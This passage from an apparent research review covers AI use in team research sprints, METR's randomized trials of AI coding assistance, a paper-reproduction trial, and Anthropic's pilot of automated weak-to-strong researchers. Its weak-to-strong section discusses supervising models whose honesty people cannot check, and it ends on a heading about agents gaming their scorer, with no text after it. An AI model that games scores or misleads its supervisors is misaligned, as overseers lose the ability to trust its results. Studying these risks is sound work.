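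The teams may have evaluated some or all of those 27 outputs, because an observer could record a decision only if the team made it visibly. The log would have a blank if a researcher read a result carefully on their own screen and silently dropped it, or if an observer fell behind while watching four people. The observers probably missed many other interactions too, since they logged fewer than three per person in 100 minutes, which seems low for people with free use of four tools. Even among the logged outputs, the share that someone evaluated could be anything from less than a fifth to all of them. The lower figure may itself be too high, because people can accept an output without reading it properly.

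The blanks are still a problem for safety work, because a team that later had to defend its result could not use this record to show which claims someone had checked.

### Private sessions as a coordination problem

Team members also lost track of one another's work. A participant called AI a multiplier "for personal work, not team work". One team had Claude summarise its hypothesis, but the summary was full of unexplained acronyms and other members struggled to understand it. In another team, one person used their own judgement to merge everyone's contributions. The third team recorded idle time while it waited for a choice of dataset. Sankaran and Banerjee also note that someone silently left the research question to Claude in the first ten minutes.

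They attribute this to the separate context each researcher builds up with an AI, consisting of the background supplied, the options rejected and the assumptions made. Teammates usually see only the final output. This also makes the consumption bottleneck worse, because a colleague who could help check the output does not know what it is based on.

Software teams have run into similar trouble. According to *Mind the Intent Gap* (2026), people who work on the same change with personal agents each end up with their own version, and merging the versions by hand brings back the coordination work the agents were supposed to save. The paper also describes one person's agent expanding a three-line request into a forty-page document and the next person's agent cutting it to five bullet points, so nobody reads the whole document. *When AI Joins the Team!* (2026) warns that undocumented knowledge may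 collect in private AI histories.

Private AI sessions do not isolate everyone. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. People now asked Claude first when they had questions they used to ask colleagues, and one employee sent it 80–90% of theirs. Yet about half reported that collaboration in their team had not changed. The interviewees were the first to respond, and they used the weaker models of August 2025, so the effect on collaboration may be different now.

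### How the teams adapted and what they wanted

About thirty minutes in, one team decided to design its experiment without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee interpret this as switching off the tools at the one stage where the team could not recover from an error. Designing experiments without AI would be a sensible rule for a playbook, because a flaw in the design spoils every result and may not show in any of them. But without a quality score, nobody knows whether the team's design was better than one Claude would have drafted.

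Another team switched from adversarial prompts to direct ones. Sankaran and Banerjee count this as a response to the same bottleneck, but this example is less convincing because the team kept using AI and complained that the adversarial style did not work well in the time available. It may just have chosen a poor style of prompt.

Afterwards, every team wanted to go through the stages in sequence instead of working in parallel, and none asked for a stronger model. Participants asked for a way to share sessions and for a coordination tool that would let Claude draw on every member's context. Two teams wanted Claude Code built into the shared tool, which would have ended the copying.

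Working in sequence would give up some of the speed that makes agents attractive, so shared sessions are the more interesting request. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built something close to them in its tool Delta, where developers write and review changes inside their conversations with coding agents. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) reports that 33 people had committed 570 changes to Delta's own code this way by mid-September 2026. The arrangement is therefore workable for a group of that size, but these counts do not measure whether its reviewers catch more errors.

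Sharing context also risks exposing private information. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), some teams used one agent with a shared memory across several group chats, and participants worried that it would share information from a small private group with a far larger one. A safety team would have to keep some material out of shared memory, such as details of dangerous capabilities or the answers to tests it plans to give its agents.

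### Whether the clock was to blame

The full title of Sankaran and Banerjee's paper ends by saying that the AI worked and the research didn't. The pilot cannot support the claim about the research, because nobody measured the quality of the research. It also had no comparison group working without AI. Four people rushing through five stages with only a search engine might have skipped their checks and lost track of one another's work too. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge this, and add that unclear roles or unpractised workflows could explain the patterns. Agreement among the three teams does not rule out these explanations, since the teams shared an employer, a set of tools and a timetable.

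Time pressure can reduce checking even when everyone has AI. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 20 freelance developers one hour for a programming task and gave 20 others four hours. The one-hour group reused AI output directly in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for the four-hour group. They also rejected output less often, 15.6% of the time compared with 22.8%. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a measure of how heavily 28 participants relied on AI advice in pathology rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure.

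For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four people from different teams at a two-day hackathon. All four wanted to check what the AI gave them. One student usually asked for small pieces of code that were easy to review, but let the AI write bigger ones during the event.

Output can also outgrow review when there is no 100-minute limit. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. The number of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated tools handled much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers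 later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss subtler defects. The developers were under a different kind of pressure, because management had told them to double their output within a year.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) set no deadline in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*. They told groups of agents to make progress in several scientific fields and not to stop. Within the first day of one run, the agents had written more notes than the two researchers could read in a week, and a full review of the output would take them months.

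Practice may narrow the gap. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looked at public code repositories that accepted agents' pull requests and found that the share accepting all of them without review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. The deadline at Microsoft probably made a general problem worse, and a more experienced team might have handled it better. A team at crunch time will have both fast agents and deadlines, so knowing the cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. The team could protect time for reading, change its tools or train its people, but the pilot gives no reason to prefer one of these over the others.

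### Predictions that a safety team could check

Sankaran and Banerjee propose seven changes to how teams work with AI, each with a prediction that a later study could refute. A safety team could test at least five of them during its ordinary projects.

| Change | Prediction | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Log decisions about AI output in the tool, where the team can see them | The record is more complete than an observer's | Keep both records in one sprint and compare the blanks |
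| Stop at set points to evaluate output together | More output passes an evaluation the team can see | Plant known errors and count those that reach the final draft |
| Share context between sessions and tools | People reuse more of one another's AI output | Count the reuse, including reuse of planted errors |
| Flag sessions that duplicate or contradict each other | Fewer failures occur when the team merges its work late | Count late conflicts and false alarms |
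| Hold back new output until someone reviews the last batch | Less unevaluated content ends up in the paper | Trace each claim to the person who checked it |

Logging takes the least effort to test and makes the other tests easier. Padmakumar and colleagues recorded screens and keystrokes instead of relying on an observer, then had a language model label how each person used the AI's output. The labels agreed with human judgements 81% of the time. A recording would capture many of the interactions that a silent observer misses, although it cannot show how carefully somebody read.

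The checkpoint prediction is almost true by definition. If a team has to stop and evaluate its output, more of the output will go through an evaluation, even if everyone approves it without reading. Counting how many planted errors teams catch is a better test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from half the errors caught to four-fifths, the test would need about 40 planted errors under each condition, and more if some teams are better at catching them than others. That many errors won't fit in one afternoon, but a team could collect them over a series of sprints.

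A team can also ask people what they understood. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select a piece of AI-assisted work and have the people responsible explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. After a sprint, a colleague from another team could do this for a few randomly chosen outputs, including some with no recorded decision. The answers would indicate how many of the outputs with no recorded decision had actually been evaluated.

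Sankaran and Banerjee suggest first testing shared context and checkpoints together against existing tools, with the same facilitation. If the combination worked, the team would not know which part had helped, so it would do better to test each separately as well. It could also give one group private tools and more time, because Sankaran and Banerjee predict that either shared context or extra time will raise the share of output that teams evaluate together.

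Testing their prediction about isolation requires a group without AI. They expect teams with AI to communicate less with one another and to interact more with AI than teams without it. Only the communication part is worth testing, since a team without AI cannot interact with it. Such a comparison is feasible. *Lessons from an AI-Sprint* (Wendering, Ratkovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-day experiment in which 22 early-career researchers improved manuscripts with and without AI. A safety team that will use agents in any case could leave out the group without AI and compare ways of using agents instead.

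Requiring people to use AI together may also backfire. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, working in pairs. Half the pairs had to discuss a plan on a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript, while the others worked as they pleased. The structured pairs' plans scored about 5 points lower on a 22-point scale, and their odds of producing a plan at all were roughly an eighth of the other pairs'. The structured pairs all worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, so the time of day may explain some of the difference. Many participants also never carried out the protocol. Of the 165 whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 77 could not meet their partner online and only 37 used Copilot jointly as intended. A safety team should therefore make sure that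 its shared tools work, and that people can use them, before it starts a timed sprint.

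## Randomized trials of AI assistance in coding and in reproducing papers

Unlike the Microsoft sprint, randomized trials compare work done with AI to work done without it. METR has run two trials with software developers, and another group has timed people reproducing the results of published papers. The measured effects of AI range from a modest slowdown to a doubling of speed. The people, tasks and models differed so much between the trials that these results could all be right.

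### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split the bigger ones into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take them with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. Because the list came first, AI could not influence which tasks they chose or how they divided them.

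The developers earned $150 an hour, reported their own times and usually recorded their screens. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI, and did so in 16% of the AI-allowed recordings that the researchers analysed. The trial therefore measured the effect of letting people use AI, which is the choice a team makes when it adopts a tool.

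Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result is from early 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, so it can't be used to estimate how agents affect developers' speed now. The trial is still useful for its method and for its evidence on how well people judge their own speed.

### How METR estimated the effect

Dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it gives a much larger slowdown, 34%. But by chance, the tasks in the AI group were slightly harder. The developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the others. Dividing 1.34 by 116/106 to adjust for this gives 1.22, which is already close to the published result.

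Becker and colleagues made this correction task by task, with a regression on the logarithm of time:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast of how long it would take without AI. The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not. The constant α sets the baseline, δ describes how actual times rise with forecasts, and ε is the variation left over. Because the model uses logarithms, β represents the same proportional change for short and long tasks. The estimate of β was about 0.174, and e^0.174 is 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

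The developers' forecasts made the result more precise because they predicted actual times fairly well, with correlations of about 0.6. The forecasts could not bias the result because the developers made them before the coin toss. A safety team can copy this step, which takes about a minute per task.

The result held up under several checks. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% when the researchers used the length of the recordings and 24% when they used the developers' own reports. However, only 16 people took part. The evidence is also modest by the standard of *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. At that level, luck alone would produce a result at least as large in no more than one of 200 trials. The interval from 2% to 39% implies about one in 37.

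### Why AI slowed these developers

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and found evidence for five and against six. They could not decide about the other ten. Four of the five concern the work and the tools: the developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, the projects were large and complex, the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time on AI-allowed tasks reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote.

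The remaining cause, excessive optimism about AI, helps explain how the others could produce a slowdown. Developers didn't have to use AI, so if they had noticed that it was slowing them down, they could have stopped, and the AI-allowed tasks would have taken about as long as the rest.

Several other explanations for the slowdown fit the evidence poorly. Developers spent only 4% of their time on AI-allowed tasks waiting for the AI, and only three of 54 recordings of AI-forbidden tasks showed someone using it. Inexperience is harder to rule out. The slowdown did not shrink over people's first 50 hours with Cursor, but the one developer with more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer reported having started with over 100 hours of experience. With that person's tasks included, the estimated speedup for experienced users fell to about zero.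 A team of half a dozen people will be tempted to explain its results person by person, and a single correction can undermine those explanations just as easily.

The causes also suggest where the result would not apply. Becker and colleagues say their findings are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. Much safety research consists of new experiments with little existing code. A team that maintains a large body of evaluation software its members know very well is closer to the trial's setting.

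### Felt and measured speed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their task times by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut them by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers were wrong about AI's overall effect, but they were better at judging which tasks suited it. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save the most time, and it slowed them down more on tasks where they expected it to save less.

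The developers' failure to notice isn't surprising, since they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and couldn't compare the two times. Some said that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% of the group kept using Cursor after the trial. They may have thought the work was faster because it was easier.

People can also underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, on a small standard programming task. Participants in that trial estimated their gain at about 35%, but the measured gain was 56%. A team therefore cannot correct its impressions by subtracting a standard amount. The players in METR's tabletop exercise guessed that imaginary agents would make them 3 to 5 times faster, and they had even less evidence for their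 estimate than these developers had.

### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools, including coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results separately for the two groups:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
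|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The evidence that the effect changed between the trials is somewhat stronger. The time taken with AI fell from 1.19 to 0.82 times the time taken without it, an improvement by a factor of 1.45. If the two estimates are independent, the interval for that factor runs from about 1.05 to 2. However, six of the original developers did not return, so some of the change may reflect who stayed.

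New developers gained less from AI than returning developers did. This is puzzling because the new developers' projects included smaller and newer ones, where the first trial's findings suggest AI should help more. One possible explanation is that this trial was missing the people and tasks that gain most from AI, and METR has several reasons to think it was.

More developers than before declined to take part or dropped out because they did not want to do half their work without AI. They are probably the developers who expect the most from AI. If they are right, the trial lost the developers whom AI speeds up the most.

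Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Randomization cannot correct for this selection because only the tasks that people submit are randomized. Suppose AI makes developers 5 times faster on the fifth of their tasks that they withhold, and 1.06 times faster on the rest. The trial would measure a speedup of 1.06, but the average across all tasks, on the log scale that METR uses, would be 1.45.

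METR cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept working without AI. METR thinks this probably added to the selection effect. The pay cut also makes the two trials harder to compare.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task when randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the no-AI tasks they did finish were easier, which would make working without AI look faster than it is.

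Many developers worked on something else while an agent was busy, and some found it hard to say how long a task had taken. If an agent runs for an hour and needs 15 minutes of attention, the developer could report either figure, and the choice changes the estimated speedup by a factor of four.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and only very weak evidence about the size of the gain. That conclusion depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. In the first trial, they were wrong about whether AI helped at all, but they did rank the tasks sensibly by how much it would help, which is enough to support the conclusion.

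An independent reanalysis supports the same conclusion. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found that AI reduced task time by 6% across the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. When TFD assumed that half of the relevant tasks and developers were missing, and that they resembled those with the largest time savings in the sample, the estimated reduction rose to about 20%, a speedup of 1.25x. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large speedup, but they don't cover tasks unlike any in the data, such as the 20-hour jobs that one developer held back. The true speedup could therefore be well above 1.25x, and the trial data can't establish whether it is.

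### Six other designs

METR lists six other ways to measure the effect of AI on productivity. Some would suit a small safety team much better than others.

Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, are the most promising. People may accept restrictions for a week that they would not accept for months. A safety team also has an advantage over METR because the team's lead can ask everyone to submit all their tasks of a certain kind. But a week produces few tasks, and people may work unusually hard when they know the experiment will end soon.

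Another option is to randomize people, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. Participants can't withhold individual tasks, and those with AI can run several agents at once. But METR expects more people to refuse, because some already dislike giving up AI for half their tasks. This design also needs more participants, because people differ so much in speed. In a team of six, with three people in each group, one very fast programmer could determine the result.

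In evaluations, agents do tasks alone, so nobody has to work without AI, and METR already produces many of them. But evaluations measure what agents can complete, and writing a playbook also requires knowing how much faster people work with agents.

Observational data come from work that people are doing anyway. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of the work, and METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent. The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13.

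METR treats these ratios as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use agents for extras they would never have built by hand. In a sample of one person's work, such tasks made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. The language model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's. The transcripts leave out work done without AI, such as meetings, so the ratios probably exceed the speedup across a whole working day. Epoch AI, a research group, gives a similar warning about its own estimates, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently.

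The person with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others usually ran one or slightly more. This suggests that trials in which people do one task at a time could miss part of the gain, though it does not prove that parallel work caused the gain.

Questionnaires cost even less to run. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much faster they did the same tasks with AI and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. The two can differ because people take on more unimportant tasks that AI has made quick.

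There are good reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents reported a gain in value of 10 times or more on at least two questions. METR could see the public output of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. A safety team could still ask its members the same question every month to spot kinds of work that deserve a proper trial. METR recommends asking about value and, where possible, asking managers.

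METR also suggests giving participants fixed tasks instead of letting them choose. Participants then can't hold back the tasks that suit AI, and several people can do the same task under different conditions. The tasks are somewhat less realistic, since they aren't work the participants already needed to do. A 2026 trial used this design on a job that safety teams also have to do.

### Reproducing papers with and without an agent

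Before relying on a published result, a researcher may want to rerun the paper's code and see whether it gives the same number. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can do this. By 2026 the best agents solved nearly all of its tasks, so Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* how much time an agent saves a person reproducing a paper.

The study used one result from each of 20 papers, half from machine learning and half from the social sciences. The participants were five of the study's own authors, none of whom had come across their assigned papers during the selection. Each attempted ten papers, five with an agent and five without. Papers and conditions were assigned at random, with the constraint that every paper was attempted at least once with the agent and at least once without. There were 50 sessions, 25 of each kind, each limited to three hours. The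 agent was Codex running GPT-5.4. In the sessions without it, participants could use ordinary web search but no generative AI.

Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The reported uncertainty implies a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.8, and the result meets the stricter 0.005 significance threshold. The regression resembled METR's, but instead of forecasts it used a separate term for each paper and each participant to account for differences in paper difficulty and participant speed.

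Five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with it did. Nadgir and colleagues counted these five as taking three hours, without adjusting for the cutoff, which makes the average time without the agent too short. If all five would have taken six hours, the average log time without the agent would rise by 5/25 × ln 2, or 0.14, and the ratio of time without the agent to time with it would rise from 2.11 to 2.11 × e^0.14, or about 2.4. Six hours is only an illustration, since nobody knows how long the five would have taken.

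The trial measured how long each session lasted, not how much of that time a person spent working on it. In 19 of the 25 agent sessions, a person started the agent and it did the rest. That person could have spent much of the session on other work, so the agent probably saved more labour than time.

Other features of the trial could have made the agent look better than it is. The participants were co-authors who knew which condition they were in and may have hoped for a particular result. The trial checked whether outcomes were correct only by comparing them with the published numbers. At least one attempt matched the published number for 18 of the 20 papers, but we can't tell from this whether the sessions with the agent were as accurate as the others. Nadgir and colleagues also note that people who reproduce a paper by hand come to understand its code and data. A safety team may need that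 understanding when deciding whether to trust the method.

The result doesn't contradict METR's first trial. The agent was more than a year newer, and the participants were working with code they had never seen. They spent much of their time installing software and fixing broken scripts, which the agent was especially good at. It fully or partly resolved all but two of the 114 obstacles it met, while people working alone left 11 of 60 unresolved. The selection also favoured papers that would run smoothly, with available code and data and less than 45 minutes of computing. A roughly twofold gain is a reasonable starting guess for similar checks of published work, but not for designing a new experiment.

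### How many tasks a trial needs

The number of tasks depends on the size of the speedup and on how much task times vary for other reasons. Let σ be the standard deviation of log time within each arm, meaning the group of tasks with AI or the group without. Let s be the true speedup. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 0.05 significance level, each arm needs about this many tasks:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln s)²

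If σ is 0.8, roughly two-thirds of the tasks that typically take four hours would take between 1.8 and 8.9 hours, since e^0.8 is about 2.2. The numerator of the formula is then 2 × 7.85 × 0.64, or 10.05.

- For a speedup of 1.25, ln s is 0.223 and its square is 0.0498. Each arm needs 10.05/0.0498, or about 200 tasks.
- For a speedup of 2, ln s is 0.693 and its square is 0.480. Each arm needs 10.05/0.480, or about 21 tasks.

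The spread matters as much as the speedup. The confidence interval and arm sizes in METR's first trial imply a σ of about 0.62 once the forecasts have explained part of the variation. The next table compares the two values of σ, and adds the stricter significance level:

| True speedup | Tasks per arm, σ = 0.8 | Tasks per arm, σ = 0.62 | Tasks per arm, σ = 0.8, at the 0.005 level |
|---|---|---|---|
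| 1.25 | 202 | 121 | 342 |
| 1.5 | 61 | 37 | 104 |
| 2 | 21 | 13 | 35 |

These figures assume that the tasks are independent of each other. If a few people do all the tasks and AI helps some of them much more than others, the trial needs more participants as well as more tasks for its result to apply to other people.

Suppose a safety team has six researchers who each finish two suitable tasks a week. A trial that can detect a 2x speedup needs 42 tasks and takes three and a half weeks. A trial that can detect a 1.25x speedup needs about 400 tasks and takes nearly eight months, by which time the agents will have changed. A small team should therefore test only for large speedups. A 1.25x speedup would rarely change a plan for crunch time anyway, while a playbook may depend on a speedup of 2x or more.

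Detecting a speedup takes less data than estimating its size precisely. If the team ran 21 tasks per arm and measured a speedup of exactly 2, the 95% interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.2. The team would know that AI helped, but not whether a ten-week job would now take eight weeks or three. If a playbook assumed a speedup of 4 for the kind of task in the trial, this result would be evidence against that assumption. With 200 tasks per arm, the interval would narrow to about 1.7 to 2.3.

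A trial needs fewer tasks to detect a larger speedup from AI, which can offset the extra work of doing each task without AI. METR's survey report warns that this extra work may make trials more expensive as AI improves. But if tasks take two hours with AI, a trial to detect a speedup of 1.25 adds about 100 hours of work for the team, while one to detect a speedup of 2 adds about 42. Getting people to do the tasks without AI is a harder problem than the added hours.

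A small team could avoid much of METR's trouble by choosing one common kind of task, such as reproducing a result or building a new evaluation, and including every task of that kind in the trial for a month. Each researcher would write down a forecast before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI, and afterwards record the elapsed time and the time they spent paying attention. They would finish the tasks assigned to be done without AI even when the work was tedious, and the team would include abandoned tasks in the results. Some of METR's developers said that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so a colleague who doesn't know which tasks used AI should also check the finished work for errors.

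## Anthropic's pilot on weak-to-strong supervision

The tasks in the randomized trials took people a few hours each. In April 2026 Anthropic published a pilot in which nine Claude agents spent five days on a single open research problem, choosing their own experiments and building on one another's results. Anthropic calls these agents automated alignment researchers (AARs). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the pilot in technical detail, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarizes it. The agents scored far higher than two of the researchers had, but one of their methods made no measurable difference when Anthropic tried it on a production model.

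### A weak teacher and a strong student

Developers shape today's models largely through human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and training reinforces the ones they rate highly. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* what would happen when people no longer can. For example, if a model wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could reliably judge whether the code was safe to run or whether the model was describing it honestly.

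Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had no superhuman model to study, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI. The small model labelled a set of examples, making many mistakes. The researchers then trained the large model on those labels and checked whether it performed better than the small one.

The student might copy the teacher's errors, since training rewards it for matching the labels. But it could also outperform the teacher, because a large model may already have learned from its original training text how to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The teacher's labels would then only need to indicate which task to do. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. An extra training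 term that encouraged confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much poorer when the task was to judge chatbot replies.

The stand-ins are imperfect in ways that probably make the problem easier. A future model will have learned from human writing how people judge things, so it may imitate human errors easily, while today's large models have had little reason to learn how small models err. Today's models have also learned from many examples of people doing these tasks well. There may be no such examples of superhuman work, which could make superhuman abilities harder to draw out.

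### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model gets when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of test questions right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.25. A student that scores 79% has a PGR of 0.95. A student that scores 56% has a PGR of −0.2, which is negative because it did worse than its teacher.

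PGR is less precise when the gap is small. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which translates to an error of 0.075 in PGR if the gap is 20 points and 0.3 if it is 5 points.

A more basic limitation is that calculating PGR requires the correct answers. Researchers have them in these experiments because they choose tasks that people can already grade. Someone supervising a superhuman model would not have them, and so could not try many training methods and keep the one with the highest PGR. A method found this way has to work on new problems where nobody can calculate its PGR, so how well it transfers matters more than its PGR in the experiments.

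### Nine agents and a remote scorer

Wen and colleagues used two small open models from the Qwen family. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and the student had 4 billion. The gap between them was substantial, the teacher did better than guessing, and each training run took less than two hours.

The researchers built three datasets of two-way choices, in which models judged which of two chat replies was better, whether a mathematical solution was correct, or whether code was correct. Each dataset had some test questions similar to its training data and others that were harder or came from different sources. The agents did their research on the chat data.

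Each agent, a copy of Claude Opus 4.6, had a separate workspace with tools for training models and the researchers' code for several older methods. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code to a common store. Their workspaces held no correct labels, so to test a method, an agent sent its student's predictions to a remote scorer, which returned a PGR. There was no limit on the number of submissions.

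Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR on the chat data was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues call this task outcome-gradable, meaning a trusted measure can score the result automatically. They chose it partly for that reason, and Anthropic says most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

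### One discovered method, step by step

The method that is easiest to follow is called MDL Curriculum, and it reached a PGR of 0.68. It changes the order in which the student sees the teacher's labels:

1. The teacher labels every training example and gives a probability for each answer.
2. The agent's program picks the half of the examples on which the teacher is most confident.
3. The student trains on that half only, going through it twice.
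4. The same student then trains on all the examples, going through them three times. Each adjustment is now half as large.
5. At test time, the student answers without the teacher.

This helps if the teacher is right more often when it is confident. For example, a teacher might be right on 70% of examples overall, with 85% on the half it is more confident about and 55% on the rest. The student would then begin with 15% of its labels wrong instead of 30%, so it would have a better chance of learning the real pattern. The smaller adjustments in the fourth step let it learn from the remaining examples without their errors overwriting what it learned first.

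One of the four methods that the researchers tuned by hand also trained the student on the teacher's confident labels, and a person could easily have thought of adding the second round of training. None of the four methods scored above 0.23.

One of the more elaborate methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separated better replies from worse ones, without using labels. It gave more weight to examples where this pattern agreed with the teacher. It then trained the student to give confident answers that stayed the same when the two replies swapped places, and combined 16 students trained this way.

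Wen and colleagues worried that the agents would just keep adding tricks. The methods' complexity rose with the score early on, then stayed about the same as the score kept rising. The agents often removed parts of a method to see whether those parts mattered. The researchers could still understand the methods. They report that checking them took far less time than inventing them would have, which is encouraging for a team worried about review, but they give no hours for either.

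### What helped the agents and what held them back

The researchers compared two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team received its own short, deliberately vague starting direction. Clark (2026) quotes one example in *Import AI 454*, "combining weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation". Unsupervised elicitation means drawing out what a model knows without giving it labels. The other team received no directions. The directed team improved much faster and finished higher, but the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score, or a little below 0.69.

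Without directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues tracked this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculating the entropy of the result:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. If nine agents work on nine different families, H is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. If seven of them work on self-training and the other two both work on one other family, H falls to 0.76 bits. Entropy stayed higher in the directed team.

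However, there was only one team of each kind, and the agents in a team read one another's findings, so a team's nine results are not independent. A lucky early discovery could have improved the whole directed team's results. Later evidence is also mixed. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) ran six kinds of research agent on 18 machine-learning tasks, three times each, and found no significant link between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final result. Agents did better when they improved early and kept moving in a few consistent directions.

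These findings are compatible because Zou and colleagues measured variety within a single agent's work, whereas Anthropic's directions made the agents differ from one another. Each agent could still pursue one line of research. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Anthropic's August follow-up on ten alignment failures, found that starting from people's ideas did not help newer agents. A team should test whether directions help its own agents before it assigns people to write them.

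In smaller development runs, which the researchers did not repeat at full scale, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing an idea, planning, writing code, running a quick test, training in full and analysing the results. When an idea rested on a doubtful assumption, agents following this sequence ended up running a full experiment too early. Agents that could organise their own work tested the assumption first with a small experiment.

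Detailed ideas prepared in advance also worked badly. Claude wrote a large pool of them, but many were variations on self-training, and others sounded sensible but failed in practice. An agent that chose its own ideas along the way could change course after the first bad result. Hobbhahn advises writing well-scoped proposals before crunch time. Anthropic didn't test detailed proposals written by people, but the result suggests that a proposal should specify the question and the measure of success and leave the choice of method open.

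Two smaller lessons concern how agents use past results. Agents made better use of one another's findings when each had a full local copy to browse, because a keyword search misses findings that the agent's search terms don't cover. Letting agents read the training logs also helped. An automatic search that uses only final scores may drop a good idea because one setting was wrong, whereas an agent with the logs can find the faulty setting and try again.

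### Score gaming that nobody predicted

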